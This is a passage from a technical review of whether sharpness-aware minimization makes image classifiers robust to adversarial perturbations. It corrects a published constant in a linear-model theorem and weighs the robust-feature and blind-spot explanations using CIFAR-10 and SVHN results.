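Zhang and colleagues also argue that SAM improves robustness by making a network rely more on robust features, as adversarial training does. A predictive pattern is a robust feature if small input changes cannot reverse it, and a non-robust feature if they can. Crawford and colleagues dispute that SAM causes this shift. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on theorems about a very simple classifier, which predict the direction and size of the shift. The published size is far too large because of an algebra mistake, which a reader can check with a table of the normal distribution.

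### One robust feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced the model to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $n+1$ features. The robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $n$ features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. (Here $n$ counts features, not training examples, and $\eta$ is no longer a learning rate.)

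With $\eta = 0.2$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the sum of a hundred has the right sign 97.7% of the time. A robust feature with $p = 0.95$ is less accurate than this sum, but an attacker has to change it by more than 1 to reverse its sign. Changing each weak feature by 0.4 is enough to make the whole group look like the opposite class.

In this model, an attack of that size, $2\eta$, limits the robustness of every accurate classifier, however it is trained, including with SAM. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most $p\delta/(1-p)$, which is $19\delta$ for $p = 0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy would then have at most 19% robust accuracy.

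Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. So if SAM shifts a network towards robust features, it could plausibly make the network more robust without adversarial training.

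### The best weight under standard and adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues study a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. The best classifier gives all the weak features the same weight, because equal weights produce the strongest signal for a given amount of noise. Only the ratio of the robust feature's weight to this shared weight affects the prediction, so one can set the shared weight to 1 and call the robust feature's weight $w$.

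Suppose the label is $+1$. The weak features then add up to a normal variable with mean $n\eta$ and variance $n$. The robust feature adds $w$ with probability $p$ and subtracts it otherwise. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, clean accuracy is

$$A(w) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\eta + w}{\sqrt n}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\eta - w}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

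Standard training in this model picks the $w$ that maximizes $A$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p\,e^{-(w+n\eta)^2/2n} = (1-p)\,e^{-(w-n\eta)^2/2n}.$$

The two exponents differ by $2\eta w$, so $p/(1-p) = e^{2\eta w}$ and the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2\eta}.$$

Bayes' rule weighs the evidence in the same way. The robust feature raises or lowers the log odds of the label by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and a weak feature with value $x_i$ changes them by $2\eta x_i$.

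Now let an attacker change every weak feature by up to $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ smaller than $\eta$. The worst attack moves each one towards the wrong class, which reduces its mean from $\eta$ to $\eta - \epsilon$. Adversarial training maximizes accuracy under this attack, so the same derivation with the smaller mean gives

$$w_{\text{AT}} = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{2(\eta-\epsilon)} = w^*\,\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}.$$

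A budget of half $\eta$ doubles the weight $w$ on the robust feature. As $\epsilon$ approaches $\eta$, the weight grows without limit and the classifier ends up ignoring the weak features. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ rises with $w$ up to $w_{\text{AT}}$.

### Why SAM's weight exceeds the standard one

In the theorem, SAM chooses the weight with the best worst-case accuracy within the radius $\rho$:

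$$w_{\text{SAM}} = \arg\max_w \min_{|v|\le\rho} A(w+v).$$

Accuracy rises until $w^*$ and falls after it, so the worst point between $w-\rho$ and $w+\rho$ is one of the two ends. If one end is less accurate than the other, moving $w$ slightly toward the more accurate end improves the worst case. The two ends must therefore be equally accurate at SAM's weight.

What remains is to compare how fast accuracy falls on each side of the peak. At a distance $s$ from $w^*$, the slope is

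$$A'(w^*+s) = -c\,e^{-(w^*+s)^2/2n}\,\sinh(\eta s),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The $\sinh$ term has the same size at equal distances above and below the peak. The exponential is larger below, because $w^*$ is positive and $w^*-s$ is closer to zero than $w^*+s$ is. Accuracy thus falls faster below the peak than above it. An interval centred on $w^*$ would have its worst point at the lower end, so SAM has to move the interval up, and $w_{\text{SAM}} > w^*$.

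### The size of the shift

Near the peak, the accuracy lost by moving a distance $s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{s^2}{2} - \frac{k s^3}{3},$$

where $k$ is the relative rate at which the exponential factor shrinks as $w$ increases. If SAM's weight is $w^* + \Delta$, the ends of its interval lie at $s = \Delta+\rho$ and $s = \Delta-\rho$. Setting the two losses equal and keeping the largest terms gives $2\Delta\rho \approx \tfrac23 k\rho^3$, or $\Delta \approx k\rho^2/3$. The factor $e^{-w^2/2n}$ shrinks at the rate $k = w^*/n$, so

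$$w_{\text{SAM}} \approx w^* + \frac{w^*\rho^2}{3n}.$$

Zhang and colleagues instead published $w^* + \tfrac23 w^*\rho^2$. In their proof, they first write the exponential with a denominator of $n$ instead of $2n$, then drop the denominator a few lines later, leaving $e^{-w^2}$, for which $k = 2w^*$. The workshop paper by Wei and colleagues contains the same error. The published shift is too large by a factor of $2n$, which would be about 6,000 if there were as many weak features as colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

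The form of the published result suggests an error. In the formula for $A(w)$, the weight appears only as $w/\sqrt n$, because $\sqrt n$ is the spread of the weak features' sum. The radius should therefore also appear only as $\rho/\sqrt n$. The corrected shift contains $\rho^2/n$, but the published one contains $\rho^2$ without the division by $n$.

A numerical example settles the matter. Take $n = 100$, $\eta = 0.2$, $p = 0.95$ and $\rho = 1$, so that

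$$A(w) = 0.95\,\Phi(2 + w/10) + 0.05\,\Phi(2 - w/10).$$

The best standard weight is $\ln 19/0.4 = 7.361$. SAM's weight is the one that makes the last two columns equal:

| Weight $w$ | Accuracy at $w-1$ | Accuracy at $w+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7.361 (standard training) | 0.99170 | 0.99172 |
| 7.386 (corrected formula) | 0.99171 | 0.99171 |
| 12.27 (published formula) | 0.98959 | 0.98706 |

The published formula's error remains at smaller radii, which matters because both formulas assume a small radius and 1 may be too large for the published one. With $\rho = 0.1$, the published formula gives a weight of 7.410, and the upper end of the interval then loses more than eight times as much accuracy as the lower end. The correct weight exceeds $w^*$ by only about 0.0002.

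### The exchange rate between radius and budget

Zhang and colleagues use their formula to work out which SAM radius and which adversarial training budget lead to the same weight on the robust feature. The published relation and its corrected version are

$$\text{published: } 2 + \frac{3}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{corrected: } 2 + \frac{6n}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}.$$

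In the example, a SAM radius of 1 corresponds to an adversarial training budget of 0.08 under the published relation and 0.0007 under the corrected one. The next table compares the resulting classifiers on clean data and under an attack that changes every weak feature by 0.1. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 doubles the standard weight.

| Training | Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
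|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.361 | 99.19 | 94.10 |
| SAM, corrected formula | 7.386 | 99.19 | 94.12 |
| SAM, published formula | 12.27 | 98.84 | 95.82 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 14.72 | 98.48 | 95.95 |

With the correct constant, SAM achieves less than a hundredth of adversarial training's gain in robust accuracy, rather than the more than nine-tenths implied by the published constant.

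To match adversarial training here, SAM would need a radius of about 17.9, found by solving $A(14.72-\rho) = A(14.72+\rho)$ directly. The published relation gives 1.22 because it uses a small-radius formula that is no longer accurate at that distance. With the larger radius, SAM would have to account for every weight from about $-3.2$ to $32.7$. At the negative weights in this range, the robust feature counts as evidence for the wrong class.

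These figures leave out the attacker's changes to the robust feature. Zhang and colleagues ignore them because a small change cannot reverse the feature's sign, but such a change still reduces what the feature adds to the sum. If the attacker may also move $x_1$ by 0.1, adversarial training's best weight rises from 14.7 to about 16.4. The simplification therefore makes the gap between the two methods look slightly smaller than it is.

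The numbers also depend on the scale of the weights, as sharpness does in deep networks. The SAM radius and the adversarial budget are comparable here only because the weak weights are set to 1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the exchange rate that SAM needs a much larger perturbation than adversarial training to reach the same robustness. The corrected relation strengthens that conclusion and fits the large gap between the two methods in experiments. But it undermines the model as an explanation of SAM's own gain. SAM adds 0.02 points of robust accuracy in the example, compared with 13 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a small budget. Even allowing for the model's simplicity, an effect this small gives little reason to think that the same mechanism produces the measured gain.

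The correction brings the model closer to the experiments on clean accuracy. With the published constant, SAM would lower clean accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, while with the corrected constant the drop is too small to measure. Neither version can explain why real SAM networks are often more accurate than standard ones, because the model assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, standard training already reaches the highest possible clean accuracy, and SAM can only match or lower it.

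### Perturbing every weight

The theorem assumes that SAM changes only the robust feature's weight, but SAM changes all the weights together. This difference is enough to reverse the result in the example.

Suppose a perturbation adds $a$ to the robust weight and $b$ to each of the 100 weak weights. The classifier then behaves like one with weak weights of 1 and a robust weight of

$$\frac{w+a}{1+b},$$

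and the length of the perturbation is $\sqrt{a^2 + 100\,b^2}$. Starting from $w^* = 7.361$, perturbations of length 1 can move this effective weight down to 6.19 or up to 8.69. They reach further up than down because dividing by slightly less than 1 changes a number more than dividing by slightly more than 1. (Changing the weak weights by unequal amounts does less damage here.)

Accuracy is now slightly worse at the upper end (0.99159) than at the lower end (0.99163), so SAM has to lower the robust weight to about 7.325, slightly below the standard weight, to balance them. Correcting the constant doesn't change the direction of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, but that direction holds only if SAM perturbs a single weight. When SAM perturbs all 101 weights, it relies on the robust feature slightly less than standard training does.

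The practical algorithm also differs from the theorem by taking one gradient step instead of finding the worst point in the interval. With only one weight to perturb, that step always leads away from the peak. If $w$ is below $w^*$, the algorithm moves down by $\rho$, computes the gradient there and uses it to increase $w$. If $w$ is above $w^*$, it moves up by $\rho$ and then decreases $w$. With small updates, it therefore settles at $w^*$, the same weight as under standard training, even though the worst-case objective favours a slightly larger one.

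### Linear classifiers and deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not extend directly to multi-layer networks, but they believe the insight does. Later theory gives mixed support to that belief.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied SAM with the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, on data that a linear classifier can separate without error. They prove that, for almost every such dataset and any radius, SAM and gradient descent eventually give a linear classifier weights in the same direction. The proof covers an idealized SAM with infinitely small updates. The two classes in Zhang and colleagues' model overlap, so the result does not apply to the full distribution, but it does apply to a separable finite training set, which is typical when there are more features than examples. In that case, SAM has no lasting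 effect on how much a linear classifier relies on the robust feature.

A second layer changes what happens during training. Moon and colleagues analysed a network in which the coefficient of each feature is the product of two weights, one per layer. They trained it on a single example whose features have different strengths. After a rescaling of time, the coefficient of a feature with strength $\mu$ grows at the relative rate

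$$r = 2\mu\left(1 - \frac{\rho\mu}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the length of the weight gradient, apart from a factor common to all features. Compare two features with strengths 1 and 2 when $\rho = 1$. At $N = 2.5$, the weaker feature grows at a rate of 1.2 and the stronger at 0.8. At $N = 10$, the rates are 1.8 and 3.2. SAM can therefore amplify weak features first and strong ones later, while gradient descent favours the strongest feature throughout.

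This sequence appears only for a middle range of initial weights. If the weights start too small, all the coefficients shrink to zero, and if they start large enough, the strongest feature grows fastest from the beginning. Within the middle range, a weaker feature's coefficient can temporarily grow to more than ten times the strongest feature's. Moon and colleagues also found that, in convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, SAM put relatively more emphasis on faint and background pixels than gradient descent did.

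This result counts against Zhang and colleagues' explanation. An attacker can reverse a weak feature with a smaller change than a strong one needs, so a network that relies more on weak features should be more fragile. The evidence is limited, however, because one cannot tell from a single training example which features are reliable. The preference for weak features is also temporary. If training drives the loss to zero and the direction of the coefficients converges, it converges to the same direction as under gradient descent.

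Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM suppresses features that the network has already learned well, which gives the remaining ones a chance to develop. They report better features on several image datasets in which some features are redundant or misleading. This mechanism would help whichever kind of feature the network learns second: robust features if it learns non-robust ones first, and non-robust features if it learns robust ones first.

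## The argument that SAM removes blind spots and leaves fragile features

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that SAM removes weaknesses unrelated to patterns in the data. In their account, the fragile patterns stay as fragile as before, and SAM doesn't make the network rely on more robust features.

### Features and bugs

The distinction comes from a dispute in 2019. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features. In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, labeled the image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly every label looks wrong. Yet when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen classes,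 the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the chosen class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without such patterns. Each step of the attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, on the correct one. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Images from ordinary PGD fooled the fresh network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then labelled each altered image with the class after its correct one and trained a new network on these images. The new network gave the correct label to 2.5%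 of real test images, compared with 23.7% after the same training on PGD images. It gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned from what the images visibly show and not from the alterations. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs, because they exploit a blind spot of one set of weights.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never ruled bugs out. They argued that fixing bugs cannot end adversarial vulnerability as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. If Crawford and colleagues are right, SAM is close to a test of that prediction, because it fixes many bugs but the network remains vulnerable.

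### The ensemble measure

To tell bugs from features, Crawford and colleagues ask whether other networks notice the attack. The procedure has four steps.

1. Attack one network and keep the images on which the attack succeeds.
2. Train four more networks in the same way from other random seeds, and average their predicted class probabilities.
3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon distance between this average for the original image and for the attacked one. The distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.
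4. Divide by the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the attacker's target class.

A score near 1 means that the four other networks place the attacked image about as far from the original as a typical image of another class. If the score is near 0, they place the two images almost together, so the attack exploited a bug. The division in the last step matters because more confident networks produce larger distances between images of different classes.

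Suppose the only two classes are cat and dog, and the four networks on average give a clean cat image a 95% probability of being a cat and a clean dog image 5%. If an attack on the cat image lowers their average to 90%, the score is about 0.10. If it lowers the average to 60%, the score is about 0.44, although the average is still above 50% for the correct class.

Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is a strict cut-off, as the cat example shows. Many examples that score above it may fool the attacked network but not the others, so a score above 0.10 doesn't establish that an attack reversed a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuous scale.

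### Support for the measure

If an attack adds real features of the target class, the attacked image should keep the target label under the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Crawford and colleagues tested this at a budget of 16/255. Images from ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label.

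The contrast is large, but Nakkiran's method exaggerates it somewhat. Half of each step makes the other networks more confident in the correct class, which can add evidence for that class to the image. Ordinary PGD at 1/255 doesn't add this evidence, so the bugs it finds may revert more slowly.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the training experiment with altered images that do not transfer to other networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to guessing. When the wrong label was always the next class in the list, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 7.8%. Alterations that transfer poorly between networks therefore also tend to lack learnable patterns, at least for examples built to have low transfer.

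### How the mix changes with the budget

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, then the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10, both in percent. The SAM network used a weight radius of 0.3, and the adversarially trained network used attacks of size 8/255.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard | SAM | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 / 64.3 | 79.1 / 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 / 39.6 | 7.5 / 16.2 | – |
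| 5/255 | 0.7 / 14.5 | 0.7 / 3.8 | 78.8 / 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 61.6 / 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2 / 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4 / 3.5 |

Against the standard network, almost two thirds of the successful attacks at 1/255 exploit bugs, but hardly any do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting bugs often takes smaller changes than exploiting features, and that gradient attacks tend to exploit features once the budget is large enough. The adversarially trained network shows the same decline at much larger budgets. They conclude that adversarial training protects against both weaknesses.

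These shares measure how often PGD's successful attacks are bugs, so they can miss bugs that PGD doesn't find. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks on the standard network count as bugs, yet Nakkiran searched specifically for bugs at that budget and found them for nearly every image. The adversarially trained network has a far higher share, 36.6%, probably because its features are harder to change and PGD ends at bugs more often. A lower share under SAM could therefore mean that the network has fewer bugs, or that PGD finds other adversarial examples first.

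### What SAM changes

Multiplying the failure rate by the bug share gives a rough estimate of the share of test images that fail because of bugs. The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For SVHN, Crawford and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet18, and a weight radius of 0.1. All figures are percentages of the test images, with standard training before the arrow and SAM after it.

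| Data and budget | Failures from bugs | Other failures | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 21.5 → 5.8 | 12.0 → 15.1 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 38.1 → 15.0 | 58.2 → 77.5 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 14.4 → 3.8 | 84.9 → 95.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 34.2 → 35.9 | 16.3 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.7 → 0.1 | 64.8 → 70.5 | 11.9 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 9.9 → 0.0 | 86.1 → 91.7 | 4.3 |

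In every row, SAM has fewer failures from bugs and more failures of other kinds. At the smallest budget on each dataset, the drop in failures from bugs is larger than the gain in robust accuracy. At 3/255 on CIFAR-10, SAM reduces failures from bugs by 23 points, but most of those images still fail because the attack succeeds in another way.

The counts are approximate because they include a few images that the networks misclassify without any attack. They also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, bugs account for only about 7.6 of the 12.6 points gained on CIFAR-10 at 1/255.

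A network could have both fewer bugs and more robust features, so Crawford and colleagues measured feature robustness separately. They adapted an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Their version takes its gradients from the four other networks, so that it follows patterns those networks share, and stops when the network under test makes a mistake. The table gives the average size of the change, with $\ell_\infty$ sizes converted to colour levels.

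| Data and norm | Standard | SAM | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ (levels) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ (levels) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.03 |

Adversarial training makes features about four times as hard to change on CIFAR-10 and about twice as hard on SVHN. SAM makes no difference on CIFAR-10 and leaves features slightly easier to change on SVHN. This is the most direct evidence against Zhang and colleagues, in whose theorem SAM puts more weight on robust features.

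### Clean accuracy and the fading gain

The bug account explains why SAM does not lower clean accuracy. Non-robust features help a network classify ordinary images, so adversarial training lowers clean accuracy when it suppresses them. Bugs do not help with classification, so a network can lose them without becoming less accurate. The account does not explain why SAM often raises clean accuracy, which may be a separate effect of flatness.

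The account also explains why the gain shrinks at larger budgets. For a given image, let $b$ be the size of the smallest change that exploits a bug and $f$ the size of the smallest change that reverses the features the network relies on. The network withstands an attack of budget $\epsilon$ only if

$$\epsilon < \min(b, f).$$

If an image has $b = 0.8$ levels and $f = 3.3$ levels, a standard network fails on it at a budget of one level. If SAM raises $b$ to 6 levels and leaves $f$ unchanged, the network withstands budgets of one, two and three levels but fails at four. Adversarial training raises $f$ as well, so it protects against much larger budgets.

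The measured averages fit this account only loosely. If an attacker typically needed 3.3 levels to fool a SAM network without using a bug, roughly half of the images should withstand such attacks at 3/255. But PGD fools the SAM network on 92.5% of images at that perturbation size, and only about a sixth of its successes count as bugs. Part of the difference arises because gradients taken from other networks are less efficient than the network's own. The rest probably comes from examples in the middle of the scale, which exploit patterns that only some of the networks share and don't fit the clean division into $b$ and $f$.

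### Does the ensemble capture the data's features?

Both measurements assume that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features. To support this, Crawford and colleagues cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared the predictions of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks across planes passing through three images. Two ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD agreed on 83.7% of points. Agreement was lower for two designs without ordinary convolutions, at 75.1% for a vision transformer and 66.5% for MLP-Mixer. In those designs, a feature that only one network has learned could easily be mistaken for a bug.

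In the same experiment, SAM raised the agreement between ResNet-18 networks to 87.2% with a weight radius of only 0.01. Whenever Crawford and colleagues tested a SAM network, they also trained the four comparison networks with SAM. If SAM leads networks with different seeds to the same fragile features, fewer attacks will look like bugs, whether or not the tested network has lost any blind spots.

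Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, avoided this problem by testing every attack on the same ten ordinarily trained networks. They altered images to fool a ResNet-50 and counted how often those images also fooled the ten networks. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the success rate was 56.1% when the ResNet-50 was trained with SGD and 85.5% when it was trained with SAM at a radius of 0.3. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the rate rose from 17.8% to 48.8%. Attacks on SAM networks therefore exploit more widely shared patterns, as Crawford and colleagues would predict.

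However, the transfer result is compatible with either explanation of SAM, so it doesn't show that those patterns are fragile. Gubri and colleagues attacked networks trained adversarially on tiny changes, and these attacks also transferred better than attacks on standard networks, at 62.5% on CIFAR-10 and 49.7% on ImageNet.

Greater agreement between networks could also distort the measurement of feature robustness. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the input gradients of SAM networks line up better with those of other networks. An attack that uses gradients from SAM-trained judges may therefore need smaller changes to succeed than one that uses gradients from standard judges, which could hide a real improvement in the features. This effect could hardly hide an improvement as large as adversarial training's, but SAM's entire gain is less than half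 a colour level, so even a small distortion matters.

Networks can also share blind spots. Nakkiran illustrates how a training set can cause a blind spot, using artificial images that are all black or all white apart from some noise, with 10% of them mislabeled. A simple linear classifier can still classify these images correctly after very large changes, but a ResNet18 trained until it fitted even the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a tiny change. Other networks trained to fit the same wrong labels might develop some of the same weaknesses. The ensemble measure would then count those weaknesses as features of the data.

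Crawford and colleagues use sharpness to link bugs to SAM, but this step in their argument is incomplete. Their plots show that the loss around a bug rises steeply when the image changes in random directions. SAM, however, flattens the loss with respect to the weights, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the resulting smoothing with respect to inputs was "marginal and unstable". Some other effect of SAM may remove the bugs.

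### Other architectures

Crawford and colleagues tested two residual networks, each on one dataset with one SAM radius. Results from other architectures allow a rough check of their argument. Somepalli and colleagues found that wider convolutional networks agree more across seeds, which suggests that they have fewer bugs for SAM to remove. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the WideResNet was indeed more robust than the PreActResNet-18 under standard training and gained much less from SAM.

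Vision transformers agree less across seeds, so they should have more bugs and more to gain from SAM. Yet DeiT, the transformer Zhang and colleagues tested, gained only 2.9 points. This may be because SAM fails to remove bugs in transformers. It left the agreement between Somepalli and colleagues' transformers practically unchanged, at 75.2%. These comparisons mix different networks and radii, so they only weakly support the bug account.

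### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Crawford and colleagues. The most informative test would transfer a SAM network's features to a network trained without SAM. Ilyas and colleagues devised a suitable method. It adjusts one training image until a chosen network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second image, then gives the adjusted image the second image's label. A new network trained on such images learns mainly from the features the chosen network used.

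Crawford and colleagues applied this method to CIFAR-10. A new network trained on images built with an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.4% when the images were built with a standard network. The new network was trained with SGD in both cases, and interpreting the result doesn't require an ensemble.

If SAM only removes bugs, applying the method to a SAM network should produce no extra robustness, because training the new network with SGD would introduce new bugs. If SAM makes a network learn more robust features, the new network should inherit some of them. The comparison would have to use a budget near 1/255, where SAM's advantage is large enough to detect. A positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one, because the method transfers robustness imperfectly. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust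 accuracy, but the network trained on its images had only 2.0%.

A negative result would therefore need support from a direct search for bugs. Researchers could run Nakkiran's attack on SAM and SGD networks, using the same panel of ordinarily trained networks for both, and record the smallest budget at which it succeeds. They could then use the panel's gradients to measure how large a change to a shared feature makes each network misclassify an input. Crawford and colleagues' explanation predicts that SAM increases only the budget needed for Nakkiran's attack, while Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires an increase in the size of the feature change.

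## Why a flat loss protects only close to the data

SAM's advantage over standard training fades within a few colour levels, whether SAM removes blind spots or changes features. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) give a geometric reason to expect this. They argue that a loss that is flat in the weights makes a network robust near the images where the flatness is measured, but guarantees nothing further away. They support this with a formula for the sharpness of the last layer, a bound on how fast the loss can rise around an image, and measurements of sharpness during attacks, which have held up better than the bound.

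### Sharpness of the last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives the features $h$, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. It multiplies them by a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row $j$ of $W$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,h$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

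Differentiating once more removes $y_j$, because it is a constant. The second derivatives for row $j$ are $p_j(1-p_j)$ times the products of pairs of features, so the diagonal ones add up to $p_j(1-p_j)\|h\|^2$. Summing over the classes gives the trace of the Hessian for the last layer. Walter and colleagues multiply it by the squared length of the weights, a simplified version of a correction that Petzka and colleagues proposed for the rescaling problem described above. The result is their relative sharpness:

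$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(1-p_j).$$

High confidence is enough to make the sum small. With two classes, it is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$ when the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to one class, and $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0198$ when it assigns 0.99. The formula no longer contains the correct label, so the sum is just as small when the confident prediction is wrong.

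The next table shows a two-class network as an attack lowers the probability of the correct class. The last column is the length of $p - y$, which determines the length of the weight gradient.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Curvature factor, $\sum p_j(1-p_j)$ | Slope factor, $\lVert p-y\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.014 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
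| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0198 | 1.40 |

The curvature peaks at the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, and falls off symmetrically on either side, while the slope keeps growing past the boundary.

Walter and colleagues justify focusing on the last layer by arguing that ReLU, convolutional and normalization layers add no curvature of their own. These layers are piecewise linear when the normalization statistics are fixed, so if the second derivatives at the output are zero, those for the weights within each earlier layer are zero too. The argument fails for transformers, whose attention layers do add curvature. It is most relevant to SAM in very wide networks, where Haas and colleagues found that SAM effectively perturbs only the last layer.

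### From an input change to a safe radius

To turn sharpness into a statement about attacks, Walter and colleagues translate an input change into a weight change in three steps.

1. Suppose the earlier layers never stretch a distance by more than a factor $K$. An input change of length $a$ then moves the features by at most $Ka$. As a share of the features' own length, this is $t = Ka/\|h\|$.
2. Any feature change of length $t\|h\|$ can be written as $tAh$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Since $W(h + tAh) = (W + tWA)\,h$, it has the same effect as a change to the last layer's weights of length $t\|W\|$. This is the linear-layer identity from earlier, applied to features instead of pixels.
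3. Expanding the loss in this weight change limits how far it can rise:

$$\text{rise} \;\le\; t\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W L\| \;+\; \frac{t^2}{2}\,\kappa \;+\; c\,t^3 .$$

For inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, the constant $c$ is $kmK^3/24$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ the number of features. Walter and colleagues then assume that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and drop the first term.

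What remains gives a safe radius for any tolerated rise in the loss, $\tau$. If the curvature term dominates, the radius is

$$a = \frac{\|h\|}{K}\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\kappa}},$$

so a network has to become four times flatter to double it. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the cubic term takes over and the radius stops growing at

$$a = \frac{\|h\|}{K}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{k\,m\,K^3}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 10 classes, 512 features, $\|h\| = 1$, $K = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.1, this ceiling is about 0.0008, compared with a length of at most 1 for a whole image. Under this bound, flatness alone cannot protect a network whose earlier layers amplify small changes. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee in practice.

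Their general formula for the radius contains an algebra error. In solving the cubic equation, they attach the ratio of its two coefficients to the wrong term, so the printed radius grows with the number of classes and with $K$, when it should shrink as either increases. The ceiling they state is correct, and both limits above follow directly from the inequality.

### Flattening a network by rescaling it

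Walter and colleagues tested networks trained with SGD, not SAM. They trained ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then changed the sharpness by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor between 0.25 and 50. They chose this method because it controls sharpness precisely without retraining.

Multiplying $W$ by a number larger than 1 makes the network more confident everywhere. Relative sharpness can rise or fall depending on the image, because $\|W\|^2$ grows while the sum over classes shrinks. In the two-class case, leaving out the constant lengths, doubling the weights lowers relative sharpness from 0.0198 to about 0.0008 for an image classified with confidence 0.99, but raises it from 0.48 to 1.70 for one classified with confidence 0.6. A trained network is confident on most images, so rescaling flattens the loss on average.

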